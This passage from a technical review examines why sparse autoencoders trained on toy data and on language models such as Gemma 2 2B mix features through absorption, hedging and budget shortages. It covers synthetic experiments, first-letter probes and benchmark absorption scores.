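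### One nested pair among four features

Chanin and colleagues avoided compression in their main toy data set, which has four perpendicular features of length one in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 fires on 25 percent of samples and each of the others on 5 percent, always at strength one. The SAE has four latents, an L1 coefficient of 0.00003 and a learning rate of 0.0003, and trains on 100 million samples.

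When the features fired independently, each latent recovered one feature, in both the encoder and the decoder. The researchers then made feature 1 fire only with feature 0, keeping its rate at 5 percent of samples, and changed nothing else. The latent for feature 0 kept the correct atom but stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present. The latent for feature 1 learned an atom along the sum of features 0 and 1. The other latents recovered features 2 and 3 as cleanly as before.

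This is complete absorption, as the earlier calculation predicts for any positive λ. In one run of this design, the child's latent had an activation of 1.42 on joint samples, close to the predicted √2.

The comparison with independent features makes this stronger evidence than the colour-and-shape experiment. The SAE had a latent for every feature and could learn all four, so neither the optimizer nor a shortage of latents explains the change. The features were perpendicular, but absorption doesn't depend on that. In another run, the same group packed ten features into nine dimensions, so that their cosine similarities had magnitudes of about 0.1, and raised the L1 coefficient to 0.03. The nested pair still showed the same pattern.

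TopK autoencoders are harder to test on so few features, because K can easily be too large. Chanin and colleagues therefore used 12 perpendicular features. The parent fired on 40 percent of samples, the child on 60 percent of those, and each of the other ten independently on 15 percent of samples. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the average number of active latents per sample across a batch, not the number in each sample. The text gives K = 2, but a figure caption gives K = 12, which would impose no limit on 12 latents.

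The SAE learned an absorbed pair because the atomic dictionary needs an average of 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 active latents, slightly more than the limit of K = 2. Absorption removes one latent from every sample with the child, lowering the average to 1.9, so the absorbed dictionary can reconstruct everything within the limit on average.

### Varying strengths and solitary children

Fixed feature strengths make absorption look tidier than it would be in a language model. Chanin and colleagues repeated the nested experiment, varying the parent's strength somewhat and keeping the child's at one.

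| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The researchers call this partial absorption. The child's latent supplies a fixed amount of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent adds whatever is missing. An activation of 1.27 implies that the child's atom is tilted 38 degrees towards the parent, so the child's latent supplies 0.78 of the parent's direction. The parent's latent adds the remaining 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1, and 0.12 when it is 0.9, as in the table. When the strength is 0.75, the child's latent supplies too much. The parent's latent can't subtract the excess, so it switches off and the reconstruction has a small error.

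Partial absorption can be nearly as bad as complete absorption when the parent's latent is used as a detector. The latent still fires on most joint samples, but at about a fifth of its usual activation, so a threshold chosen on ordinary samples would miss them.

Letting the child fire alone also weakens absorption, as the calculation of tilts predicts. The group trained two SAEs with different L1 coefficients on data in which the child was meant to fire without its parent 5 percent of the time.

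| L1 coefficient | Parent's latent, both fire | Child's latent, both fire | Child's latent, child alone | Implied tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.93 | about 21° |
| 0.02 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.70 | about 45° |

A stronger penalty produced more absorption, as the theory predicts, but the amounts are larger than it predicts. If solitary samples made up 5 percent of the child's firings, the tilt at the loss minimum would be at most about 5 degrees in the first run and 18 degrees in the second. Training may not have converged, as in the similar run discussed earlier, or solitary samples may have been rarer than 5 percent.

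In the second run, the encoder of the child's latent gave some positive weight to the parent, which puzzled the researchers. The activations in the table explain why. The latent's activation must be 1.40 when both features fire and 0.70 when the child fires alone. These two inputs differ only by the parent's direction, so the encoder must give that direction a weight of 0.70. A negative bias then keeps the latent off when the parent fires alone.

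Dorrell tested his condition for a local optimum by training two-atom dictionaries on three kinds of data: independent features, features that were never both off, and strongly correlated features with a few extra samples in which one was off while the other varied across its range. He repeated this for different angles between the true atoms. The dictionary kept the features separate only when the data met the condition. Strongly correlated features could meet it, but features that were never both off did not if their atoms pointed in similar directions.

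### Spare latents and telltale peaks

The same group also tried dictionaries whose size didn't match the number of features. In one experiment, four perpendicular features each fired independently on 20 percent of samples, and the SAE had eight latents. It learned all four features, but only two of the four spare latents died. Of the remaining two, one duplicated an existing latent and the other represented features 0 and 1 together. When this combined latent fired, the separate latents for those two features stayed off.

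No correlation was needed, as the earlier calculation for a spare latent predicts. One of the two dead latents could have represented features 2 and 3 together, which would also have lowered the loss without disturbing anything else, but training did not find this solution.

A second experiment used 20 perpendicular features and an SAE with only five latents, whose encoder and decoder shared weights. Features that fired more often were weaker. When the features fired independently, the SAE cleanly represented the five that contributed most to the squared error. The researchers then chose a weak feature that had no latent of its own and made it the parent of two of these five. Each child's latent picked up part of the parent's direction and a negative component of the other child's direction.

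When the group plotted how often each latent fired at each strength, the latents unaffected by this mixing had a single peak, but each mixed latent had four. For one child's latent, the peaks correspond to the parent alone, the parent with the other child, the parent with this child, and all three together. The latent fires weakly in the two cases without its own child because it responds to the parent's direction.

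Such peaks could reveal a mixed latent when the true features are unknown. However, they are this distinct only because every feature has a fixed strength, and they merge if strengths vary enough. An unmixed latent can also have several peaks if its feature naturally occurs at several strengths. Looking for multiple peaks also can't detect complete absorption at fixed strengths, because the parent's latent and the child's latent each have only one.

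### From four features to hundreds

The four-feature experiments show that co-occurrence can cause absorption in an SAE that otherwise works. They don't measure how common absorption is in language models, because its extent depends on quantities the experimenters chose, such as the variation in strength and how often the child fires alone.

Some results also depend on having so few colours and shapes. Two colours and two shapes make four pairs, so a dictionary of pairs needs no more latents than a dictionary of features. With n colours and n shapes, there are n² pairs but only 2n features, and each pair becomes rare as n grows. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the true features with larger n, unless particular colours and shapes were strongly correlated. A commenter pointed them to an earlier experiment with many more features and dimensions, in which some training settings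 had reconstructed the data perfectly. Anders replied that most of its measures were averages over all features, which could hide a failure on a few highly correlated ones.

More features can also cause a different failure. Plascencia used 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 possible parent-child pairs, and varied the share of pairs that were nested. None of the 3,500 trained SAEs recovered all the features, and none had an atom that met the criterion for a merged pair. In the main runs, reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the codes were 10 to 28 times denser than the true ones, and the closest atom to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. Doubling the training length at the best main setting for 256-atom dictionaries barely changed this.

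Nesting made little difference in these runs. Even in the best settings, SAEs matched fewer than 5 percent of the features, whether none or all of the pairs were nested. Nested children also fired less often, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of nesting. The data were much denser than in the absorption experiment, with an average of four to eight active features per sample instead of 0.4, and there were four times as many features as dimensions. With so few atoms close to any feature, the SAEs had almost no clean parent or child latents in which absorption could appear.

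## Synthetic experiments where features mix for other reasons

Absorption requires two latents, one for the parent and one for the child. When an SAE has only one latent for a correlated pair, the features still mix, but the cause is reconstruction error, not sparsity. Features can also mix when the SAE has enough latents but can't activate enough of them at once. When many features share few dimensions, training may not find clean atoms, even if the features are uncorrelated.

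### One latent for a nested pair

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with a single latent on two features, a parent A and a child B, whose directions were perpendicular unit vectors. The parent fired on 25 percent of samples and the child on 5 percent, always together with the parent and at strength one. The latent learned a mix of both features rather than A alone, with about a quarter as much weight on B as on A in both the encoder and the atom.

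This quarter can be calculated. With one latent, every reconstruction lies on a ray that starts at the decoder bias and runs along the atom. The line with the lowest squared error passes through the mean of the data in the direction of greatest variance, which is the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The variance of A is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, the variance of B is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and their covariance is 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0375. The matrix is therefore

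[[0.1875, 0.0375], [0.0375, 0.0475]].

Its larger eigenvalue is 0.197, and the corresponding eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.251). The rectifier doesn't affect the solution, because the ray can start at the point on this line nearest to the empty sample, which gives every other sample a positive activation. So the trained SAE minimized the squared error, to the reported precision.

The latent has some weight on the child, B, because B is sometimes active when the parent, A, is. If the latent had the same activation on every sample with A, its best weight on B would be 0.2, the average amount of B on those samples. Letting the activation rise when both features fire increases the weight to 0.25. The mixed atom is slightly wrong when A fires alone, but less wrong than a pure A atom when both fire. Overall, it lowers the squared error by 20 percent compared with a pure A atom with the best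 bias.

In an earlier post on the same experiments, Chanin and colleagues give a quadratic equation for the weight in an SAE without a bias. The equation gives a weight of 0.236 for these frequencies, 0.30 when the child fires in a quarter of the cases where the parent fires, and 0.85 when it fires in three quarters of them. They also plotted the loss for other frequencies and found a single minimum between A and A + B each time.

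The mixing depends on squaring the error. Tilting the atom slightly from the parent A towards the child B adds an error proportional to the tilt on samples of A alone, and removes a similar amount on joint samples, where the error was already large. When the errors are squared, the small new error adds almost nothing to the loss, while reducing the large one lowers it much more. Without squaring, the two changes count equally per sample, so a small tilt doesn't lower the loss if A fires alone more often than with B. In the post's loss curves, when A mostly fired alone, the unsquared error was lowest with the atom at pure A.

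A stronger L1 penalty doesn't remove this mixing. The child never fires without the parent, so a positive encoder weight on B doesn't make the latent fire on more samples. In the loss with the factor ½, a penalty of λ = 0.1 slightly increases the mixing, moving the bias-free optimum from 0.236 to 0.241.

### Correlation without nesting

Absorption depends on a hierarchy, but hedging needs only a correlation, which may be negative. Chanin and colleagues had A fire on 25 percent of samples and varied how often B fired when A was present and when it was absent. The last two columns of the table give the latent's weight on B, relative to its weight on A, that minimises the squared error. In one column the latent can fire on any sample, and in the other it stays off whenever A is absent.

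| Relation | P(B) when A is on | P(B) when A is off | Weight on B, any firing | Weight on B, fires only with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested | 20% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | −0.37 | −0.11 |

The trained SAEs followed this pattern. Independent features did not mix in the latent. With a positive correlation and a weak penalty, the atom contained slightly less of B than in the nested case. With a negative correlation, the weight on B became negative in both the encoder and the atom.

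The decoder bias explains the negative weight. The bias is added to every reconstruction, so squared error is lowest when the bias includes the average amount of any feature that has no latent. In the independent case, it learned B with a magnitude of 0.2, which equals B's firing rate. When B is less common in the presence of A, the bias adds too much B to samples with A, and the latent for A subtracts the excess. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent this either, because a negative encoder weight never makes the latent fire more often.

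For positive correlation, the penalty does matter. A latent with some B in its encoder may fire on samples of B alone, which increases the penalty. Chanin and colleagues report hedging at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and none at 0.1. The absence of hedging at 0.1 is hard to reconcile with the calculation. Keeping the latent off when A is absent should remove B from the encoder, but the atom should still contain a weight of about 0.1 on B, since B remains more common when A is present. Perhaps the remaining mixture was too small to notice in their plot.

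In a control with two latents, the SAEs recovered both features in the positively and negatively correlated cases, even at the weak penalty that had allowed hedging with one latent. This agrees with the earlier formula for a child that also fires alone, which predicts a tilt of less than 0.05 degrees at this penalty. For a nested pair, however, adding the second latent replaces hedging with absorption.

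Hedging also accumulates across features. In the earlier post, Chanin and colleagues trained five latents on 20 features. Five uncorrelated features fired on about 25 percent of samples, and the other 15 fired on about 10 percent, with random correlations. The latents mainly tracked the five frequent features, but each also picked up components of the others in both the encoder and the decoder. Raising the rate of the less frequent features to 15 percent made the mixing much worse.

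Tying the encoder and decoder weights helps separate hedging from absorption. An absorbed parent latent needs a clean decoder atom and an encoder that subtracts the child, which is impossible if the two share weights. *Broken Latents*, a related post that preceded *Feature Hedging*, reports that tied SAEs in toy settings avoid absorption when they have more latents than features, but not when they have fewer. By the later definitions, the second outcome is mostly hedging, which tied weights can represent.

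### Too few active latents

An SAE can have a latent for every feature but be allowed too few active latents at once. *Sparse but Wrong* tests this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40 percent of samples, so that two are active on average. Feature 0 has a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. The SAEs have five latents and use BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per sample.

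With a budget of 2, the SAE recovered all five features. For a budget of 1.8, the experimenters started training from the correct solution, so any change had to come from the loss, not an unlucky start. The latents for features 1 to 4 still drifted. Each gained a positive component of feature 0 but no component of the other three features. When the experimenters changed the correlations to −0.4, the component of feature 0 became negative.

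They then varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 while keeping the budget at 1.8. The mixing had the same sign as the correlation, grew with its size, and disappeared when it was zero. The mixing also grew as the budget fell from 2 to 1.7. Below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features, so the comparison was meaningful only up to a shortage of about 15 percent.

The paper proves that a tight budget makes the atomic dictionary unstable. Suppose two features are active but only the first one's latent fires. Tilting that latent's atom by a small amount ε towards the second feature lowers the squared error on that sample by about 2ε times the product of the two strengths. On other samples, the error rises only in proportion to ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the loss if such samples occur, even rarely.

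However, the theorem doesn't explain the experiment's signs. Strengths are positive, so the argument always favors a tilt *towards* the missing feature, even when the features are independent or negatively correlated. The paper remarks that negative correlation reverses the tilt, but this doesn't follow from the proof, which assumes an SAE without biases and a separate limit on each sample.

The discrepancy probably arises because the SAEs in the experiment have a decoder bias and share one limit on active latents across the batch. The bias can supply the average of the missing amount. The shared limit acts as a common threshold, so whether a feature's latent falls below it depends mainly on that latent's own activation, not on which other features are present. Once the bias has supplied the average, another latent can reduce the error only if its activation is correlated with the missing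 amount, and its atom then tilts in the direction of that correlation. The mechanism is the same as in the one-latent SAE, except that the shortage is of active slots instead of latents.

### Larger dictionaries and the wrong budget

*Sparse but Wrong* also includes a test with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and random correlations. The most common feature fires on 34.5 percent of samples and the rarest on 5 percent. The paper gives the true average number of active features as 11, but the stated rates add up to about 9.9.

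With a budget of 11 active latents, the SAE recovered the features. With a budget of 5, every latent was mixed, and those for common features were affected most. With a budget of 18, many latents were still correct, but others mixed several features. Too large a budget can cause mixing because a BatchTopK loss doesn't penalize additional active latents below the limit, so using the widened dictionaries described earlier, with atoms such as A − εB, adds no loss.

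With a budget of 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given number of active latents. When that number is too low, the mixed dictionary scores better than the correct one.

The starting budget also matters. The SAE still recovered the features when its budget started at 20 and fell gradually to 11, the correct value. When the budget started at 2 and rose to 11, many latents remained wrong even after it reached 11. The mixed dictionary that a tight budget favors is apparently also a local minimum, or close to one, at the correct budget.

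A correct budget can't make up for a shortage of latents. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the cleanest results came at a budget near 7.6, which the paper gives as the average number of the 25 most common features active at once. Components of the remaining features still appeared in the latents, as expected from hedging. An SAE can therefore have too few latents and too small a budget at the same time, and the best budget depends on its width.

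When features are nested, a tight budget can also produce absorption, as in the 12-feature experiment in the last section. Absorption reduces the number of active latents without causing any error. If the features are correlated but not nested, no dictionary of the same size can reduce that number without error, so the SAE spreads the error over its atoms.

### When no atoms come close

In the experiments so far, most latents still track one feature, with something extra mixed in. In Plascencia's runs with 256 features in 64 dimensions, introduced in the last section, most features instead end up with no recognisable atom.

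Each feature fired independently on one sample in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2. In a nested pair, the child could fire only if the parent did, which reduced its rate to one sample in 1,024. The share of nested pairs ranged from 0 to 1, the L1 coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the number of latents from 128 to 512, giving 165 combinations of settings. Plascencia trained 200 SAEs with exact gradients over the full data set, 20 at each of ten settings, and then 3,300 with ordinary minibatches, 20 at each of the 165 settings.

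Full recovery required each feature to have its own atom, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to that feature. An atom counted as merged if it was close to a positive combination of two features but did not have a cosine similarity above 0.9 with either. No run achieved full recovery or produced a merged atom. A third of the minibatch runs had only 128 latents, too few to recover all 256 features, but the remaining 2,200 runs could have done so.

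The table shows a selection of the full-batch results. "Median best cosine" is the similarity between a typical feature and its closest atom.

| Share of pairs nested | L1 coefficient | Latents | Median best cosine | Active latents (true features active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 123 (8) |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | 256 | 0.47 | 80 (6) |
| 0.5 | 0.003 | 256 | 0.73 | 115 (6) |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.58 | 122 (6) |
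| 0.5 | 0.001 | 512 | 0.71 | 120 (6) |
| 1 | 0.01 | 256 | 0.47 | 115 (4) |

A dictionary of 256 random atoms would have a median best cosine of about 0.34, so training found some structure. But only 215 of the 51,200 features in the 200 full-batch runs (256 per run) had a matching atom. The table counts a latent as active if its activation exceeds 10⁻⁸, so some of the active latents may contribute almost nothing.

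The ratio of active latents to active true features overstates the harm from nesting. At an L1 coefficient of 0.01, the ratio rises from 15 with no nested pairs to 28 with all pairs nested, even though the SAE's codes become slightly sparser. It rises because nested children fire less often, which roughly halves the number of true features active per sample.

The optimizer doesn't explain the failure either. Running the best full-batch setting with minibatches gave nearly the same median cosine, 0.74 instead of 0.73, about 64 times faster. Of the changes Plascencia tried, doubling the number of latents raised the share of features with a matching atom the most, but only from 0.1 to 3.6 percent.

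These runs can't show what co-occurrence does to a dictionary, because recovery failed even without nesting. A fair test would start from settings where independent features are recoverable, then add nesting while keeping each child's rate fixed, as Chanin and colleagues did with four features. Plascencia's study also uses only one random draw of the 256 directions and one architecture, a plain rectifier with an L1 penalty and no method for reviving dead latents.

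The absence of merged atoms is also weaker evidence than it looks. The child in a nested pair can be up to twice as strong as the parent, so the atom that fits the pair exactly with the lowest sparsity penalty is A + 2B. If A and B are perpendicular, this atom's cosine with B is 0.89, just under the limit of 0.9. In 64 dimensions, about three in ten of these atoms exceed the limit because random features overlap. Still, the low cosines suggest that few atoms were close to any feature or pair.

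### Minimizers and trained autoencoders

For two nested features, the dictionary with the lowest L1 loss contains the composed atom. Yet none of Plascencia's SAEs had a composed atom that met the criterion, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. These results don't contradict each other, because the two-feature result allows ideal codes for each sample, whereas the SAEs had to encode 256 crowded features in one pass. So Plascencia doesn't claim that training missed the minimum of the SAEs' own loss.

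A rough calculation suggests that the encoder is partly responsible. If each encoder row points along its own feature, then with six active features in 64 dimensions, a latent whose feature is off typically receives an input of about ±0.5 because features overlap. The latent for the weakest active feature receives about 1. A threshold between these values would miss some active features and let through many inactive ones, since about 250 features are off on each sample. Training can reduce the resulting reconstruction error by using many latents at once, as happened in these SAEs. The atoms then adapt to dense codes, so a weak encoder can also make the dictionary worse.

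Training may also have become stuck at a poor solution. Starting these SAEs from the true dictionary, as *Sparse but Wrong* does with its five features, would test this. If the atoms stayed in place, the failure from random starts would be an optimisation problem. If they drifted to the same dense solution, the cause would be the loss itself, given this encoder.

The calculated minimizers predicted the outcome well with one latent and two features, and with one nested pair among four perpendicular features. The calculations also give the direction in which atoms move when training starts near the correct dictionary. With hundreds of overlapping features and a random start, the experiments give much less reason to expect training to end at the minimum, so a proof that the best dictionary is atomic, or composed, isn't enough to predict what an SAE will learn.

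### Telling the causes apart

Several signs help identify why a latent is mixed. Comparing a latent with particular features requires knowing those features, but changing the width, budget or density does not.

- If the encoder and the atom of a latent contain the same extra feature, with the same sign and a similar weight, the SAE probably has too few latents or too small a budget. In an absorbed parent latent, the atom is clean and the encoder has a negative weight on the child. The two effects can cancel in the encoder, so the atom needs checking too.
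- A negative component of another feature in an atom argues against absorption, which adds the parent to the child's atom with a positive sign. It fits a shortage combined with negative correlation, or a budget so large that widened atoms cost nothing.
- If adding latents and continuing to train removes components from the old atoms, and those components point along the new atoms, the old latents were hedging. If a new child latent changes only the parent's encoder, the change is absorption.
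- If the atoms become more nearly perpendicular on average when the budget is raised at a fixed width, the budget was too low. *Sparse but Wrong* proposes the average absolute cosine between atoms for this purpose, and in the 50-feature test it was lowest at the true budget. The average is nearly blind to isolated absorption, since one absorbed pair among 50 otherwise perpendicular atoms raises it by only 0.0006.
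- Near-perfect reconstruction with a large share of the latents active on every sample suggests the diffuse failure that Plascencia found.

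## What is observed in autoencoders trained on language models

To test an SAE trained on a language model, researchers need a concept whose presence they can establish without the SAE. Spelling works well because every word has a known first letter. A feature for a particular word is also nested under the feature for its first letter, and this nesting should produce absorption.

### Latents for first letters

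In the absorption paper, Chanin and colleagues gave the language model Gemma 2 2B a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter it had to supply. At the new word they recorded the residual stream, the vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. They trained linear probes by logistic regression to predict the first letter from these vectors, using 80 percent of the data for training and the rest for testing. If a probe classifies a word correctly, the letter can be read from the same vector that the SAE receives.

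The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each letter, the researchers took the latent whose encoder weights were closest to the probe. Usually one latent stood out, or at most a couple.

No SAE matched the probes on F1, a score that is high only when a latent fires on most words with the letter (recall) and on few others (precision). SAEs with a higher L0 tended to have letter latents with higher recall and lower precision. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. For rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest at the lowest L0, so no single L0 was best for every letter.

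A latent can lose recall when a more specific latent fires in its place. In an SAE at layer 3 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fires on a series of S words but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires there instead. The atom of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of that for latent 6510. But its activation on "short" is about five times as large as latent 6510's activations on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

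These numbers are consistent with a nested pair whose child is much stronger than its parent. If A and B are perpendicular and B is five times as strong, the fully absorbed atom points along A + 5B. Its cosine with A is 1/√26, or 0.20, and its activation is 5.1 times the parent's strength. The atom is tilted only 11 degrees from B, compared with 45 degrees when the strengths are equal. Someone comparing atoms could easily dismiss such a small tilt, but it is enough to keep the parent's latent from activating.

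To find out whether the model uses this component, Chanin and colleagues set each latent's activation to zero in turn. They measured the change in the correct letter's logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) minus the average logit of the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back so that it would not affect the result. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced the difference by more than 6, while zeroing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085's atom and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. So the model's ability to spell "short" depended on the small S component of this atom.

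In another experiment, the researchers tried to change which first letter the model named by switching off the latent for the true letter and setting the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its usual activation. In the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often made the model name the new letter. But the averages hid large differences between words, with the edit working completely on some and having no effect on others. Absorption would produce such failures, but the researchers did not trace each failure to its cause.

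### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" example into a measurement that they could apply to many SAEs.

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent and add another only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "L" and "l", from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
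3. Estimate how much removing each latent would change the model's answer for these words.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of absorption cases divided by the number of words the linear probe classifies correctly. The researchers chose the cutoffs by inspecting examples, and they expect any lead between 0.5 and 3 to work equally well in the last step.

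The absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with a lower L0. It showed no obvious pattern by layer and varied widely between letters. The researchers found some absorption in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the Llama SAEs were TopK autoencoders.

The differences between SAEs are more informative than any single rate. At a given layer, all the Gemma Scope SAEs receive the same kind of activations and are compared with the same probe. If a letter latent misses more words in one SAE than in another, the cause must be in the SAEs, not in how the model represents those words. The direction of the differences is also consistent with sparsity pressure as the cause. A wider SAE has room for more latents for individual words, each of which can absorb the letter.

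This rate probably understates the problem because it excludes cases where the main latent still fires weakly and cases where several latents share the missing direction. For example, it would be zero in the synthetic run where the parent's latent fell to 0.22. The rate also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. Around layer 18, the model moves information about the letter from the word's position to the position where it will answer, so removing latents at the word no longer affects the result.

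### Benchmark figures

Later work mostly uses a variant from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for comparing SAEs. It doesn't require an ablation. In a formulation that Chanin and colleagues had suggested, latent j supplies the share

zⱼ(dⱼ · p) / (x · p)

of the letter's direction, where x is the activation vector, p is the probe direction, and zⱼ and dⱼ are the latent's activation and atom. This is much faster to compute and works at every layer, but it no longer shows that the model uses the component.

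The benchmark scores partial and full absorption separately, with cutoffs listed in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Full absorption requires all the main latents to be essentially off and one other latent to supply at least 40 percent of the letter's direction. The partial score measures how much other latents contribute when the main latents supply too little. It counts at most three of these other latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1 with the probe. In the first-letter study, most absorbing latents had cosines between about 0.05 and 0.15, so this cutoff could exclude many of them.

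*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gives absorption scores for SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Layer | Absorption score (%) | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.3 ± 20.2 | 16.5 |
| 14 | 33.1 ± 19.4 | 17.0 |
| 18 | 26.3 ± 23.7 | 20.9 |

The spreads probably measure variation across letters, since *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists the letter-to-letter standard deviation among the benchmark's outputs. An average of 33 percent with a spread of 19 is a poor guide to any particular letter. These SAEs explained less than 21 percent of the variance in the activations, so they may not be typical of SAEs that reconstruct well.

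An absorption score is hard to interpret without the SAE's width and sparsity (L0), so a single percentage can't describe SAEs in general. Karvonen and colleagues tested over 200 SAEs with widths from 4,000 to 65,000 and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They recommend comparing designs at several values of L0 because many of the benchmark's scores are strongly correlated with it. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also interprets the benchmark as showing high absorption at low L0.

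### Autoencoders trained on atoms

The first-letter study starts from a concept that people chose. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for parts inside the latents themselves. It treats the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2 small as data and trains a second SAE on them. This "meta-SAE" has 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and uses about four of them for each atom.

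A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with E. To test whether other decompositions also make sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's description from five options. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, compared with 20 percent by chance.

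The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance of the atoms. Four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5 percent of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, so the atoms share structure. But nearly half the variance is unexplained, and the Einstein atom isn't just a sum of the listed parts.

Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents improved the reconstruction because they carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in one with 768. For instance, the larger SAE had a latent for "make sure", and the nearest latent in the smaller one had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3.

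Other latents overlapped with existing ones, and adding them made the reconstruction worse unless the existing ones were removed. Swapping whole groups of overlapping latents reduced the number of active latents and improved the reconstruction on average. Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as a latent for "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". Simple splitting wouldn't produce that pattern, since each specific latent would then resemble a single general one.

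On one reading of these results, the latents in large SAEs are composed, and the meta-latents are closer to the features. The sparsity penalty would favor composed latents. The meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's atom with the nearest atom from a smaller SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE's performance fell only slightly.

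However, this agreement doesn't show that the parts are atomic. The meta-SAE is a sparse code too, so it can compose or mix directions for the same reasons as any other SAE. With 2,304 latents for 49,152 atoms, some hedging would be unsurprising. The network might also give related concepts similar directions. If its own feature for Einstein pointed partly towards "scientist", a meta-SAE would find that component even if the dictionary had the correct atom for Einstein.

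The other reading is that there is no single correct level of description. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They conclude that no single SAE width provides such a set, and recommend choosing a width to suit the task. They remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. In the later paper *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) grants that a latent for Einstein may be a good use of a dictionary entry.

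The choice between these readings may depend on the latent. Data with blue squares also contain blue circles and red squares, so they can favor separate atoms for color and shape if the strengths vary. Einstein, however, is always a German-born physicist. If the model represents these facts in nearly fixed proportions whenever his name appears, calling the latent composed assumes a decomposition that the data don't determine.

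### When one atom stands for a whole family

HiPACE, the study by Zhang and colleagues mentioned earlier, starts from a prediction about families of concepts such as "fruit", with the children "apple", "banana" and "pear". Each child's direction is

uᵢ = v + αrᵢ,

where v is the shared parent direction and rᵢ is what distinguishes the child. These directions have length one and are perpendicular to one another, and α controls how much the children differ. The loss is the squared error plus λ times the number of active latents.

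Suppose k children are active. A dictionary with an atom for each child has no error and pays a penalty of λk. A dictionary with only the parent atom v pays λ, but it loses every rᵢ, which leaves an error of α²k. The parent atom alone is therefore cheaper when

λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1).

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two active children and approaches 0.25 as k grows. If only one child is active, using the parent atom is never better, because it adds error without reducing the number of active latents.

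The formula compares only these two dictionaries. If the SAE had an atom for every combination of children, its loss would be λ with no reconstruction error, which is lower than the loss with the parent atom at any penalty. So the threshold matters only when the SAE has too few latents for those combinations, or when other constraints keep it from learning them.

Zhang and colleagues call the outcome "parent absorption", but it is nearly the reverse of absorption in the first-letter study.

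| | First-letter absorption | HiPACE's "parent absorption" |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms kept | Parent, and child mixed with parent | Parent only |
| What goes missing | The parent's latent on some inputs | The differences between children |
| Error in the ideal case | None | α²k |
| Penalty required | Any λ above zero, under L1 | λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1), under L0 |

The paper distinguishes the two meanings in an appendix and states that its theorem doesn't predict the first-letter kind.

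The synthetic check covered 30 combinations of family size and α. For each one, the researchers calculated the loss of both dictionaries on 20,000 samples and found the penalty at which the dictionary with the parent atom had the lower loss on half of the samples with at least two active children. With k set to the most common number of active children, the formula was never off by more than 5.3 percent. This confirms that a typical k can replace the whole distribution, but it doesn't test training, because the check compares the same two losses used to derive the formula. Trained TopK autoencoders switched within one step of the predicted budget in 12 of 16 settings. The other four all had families of 16 children, and there the autoencoders kept a parent atom alongside atoms for the differences.

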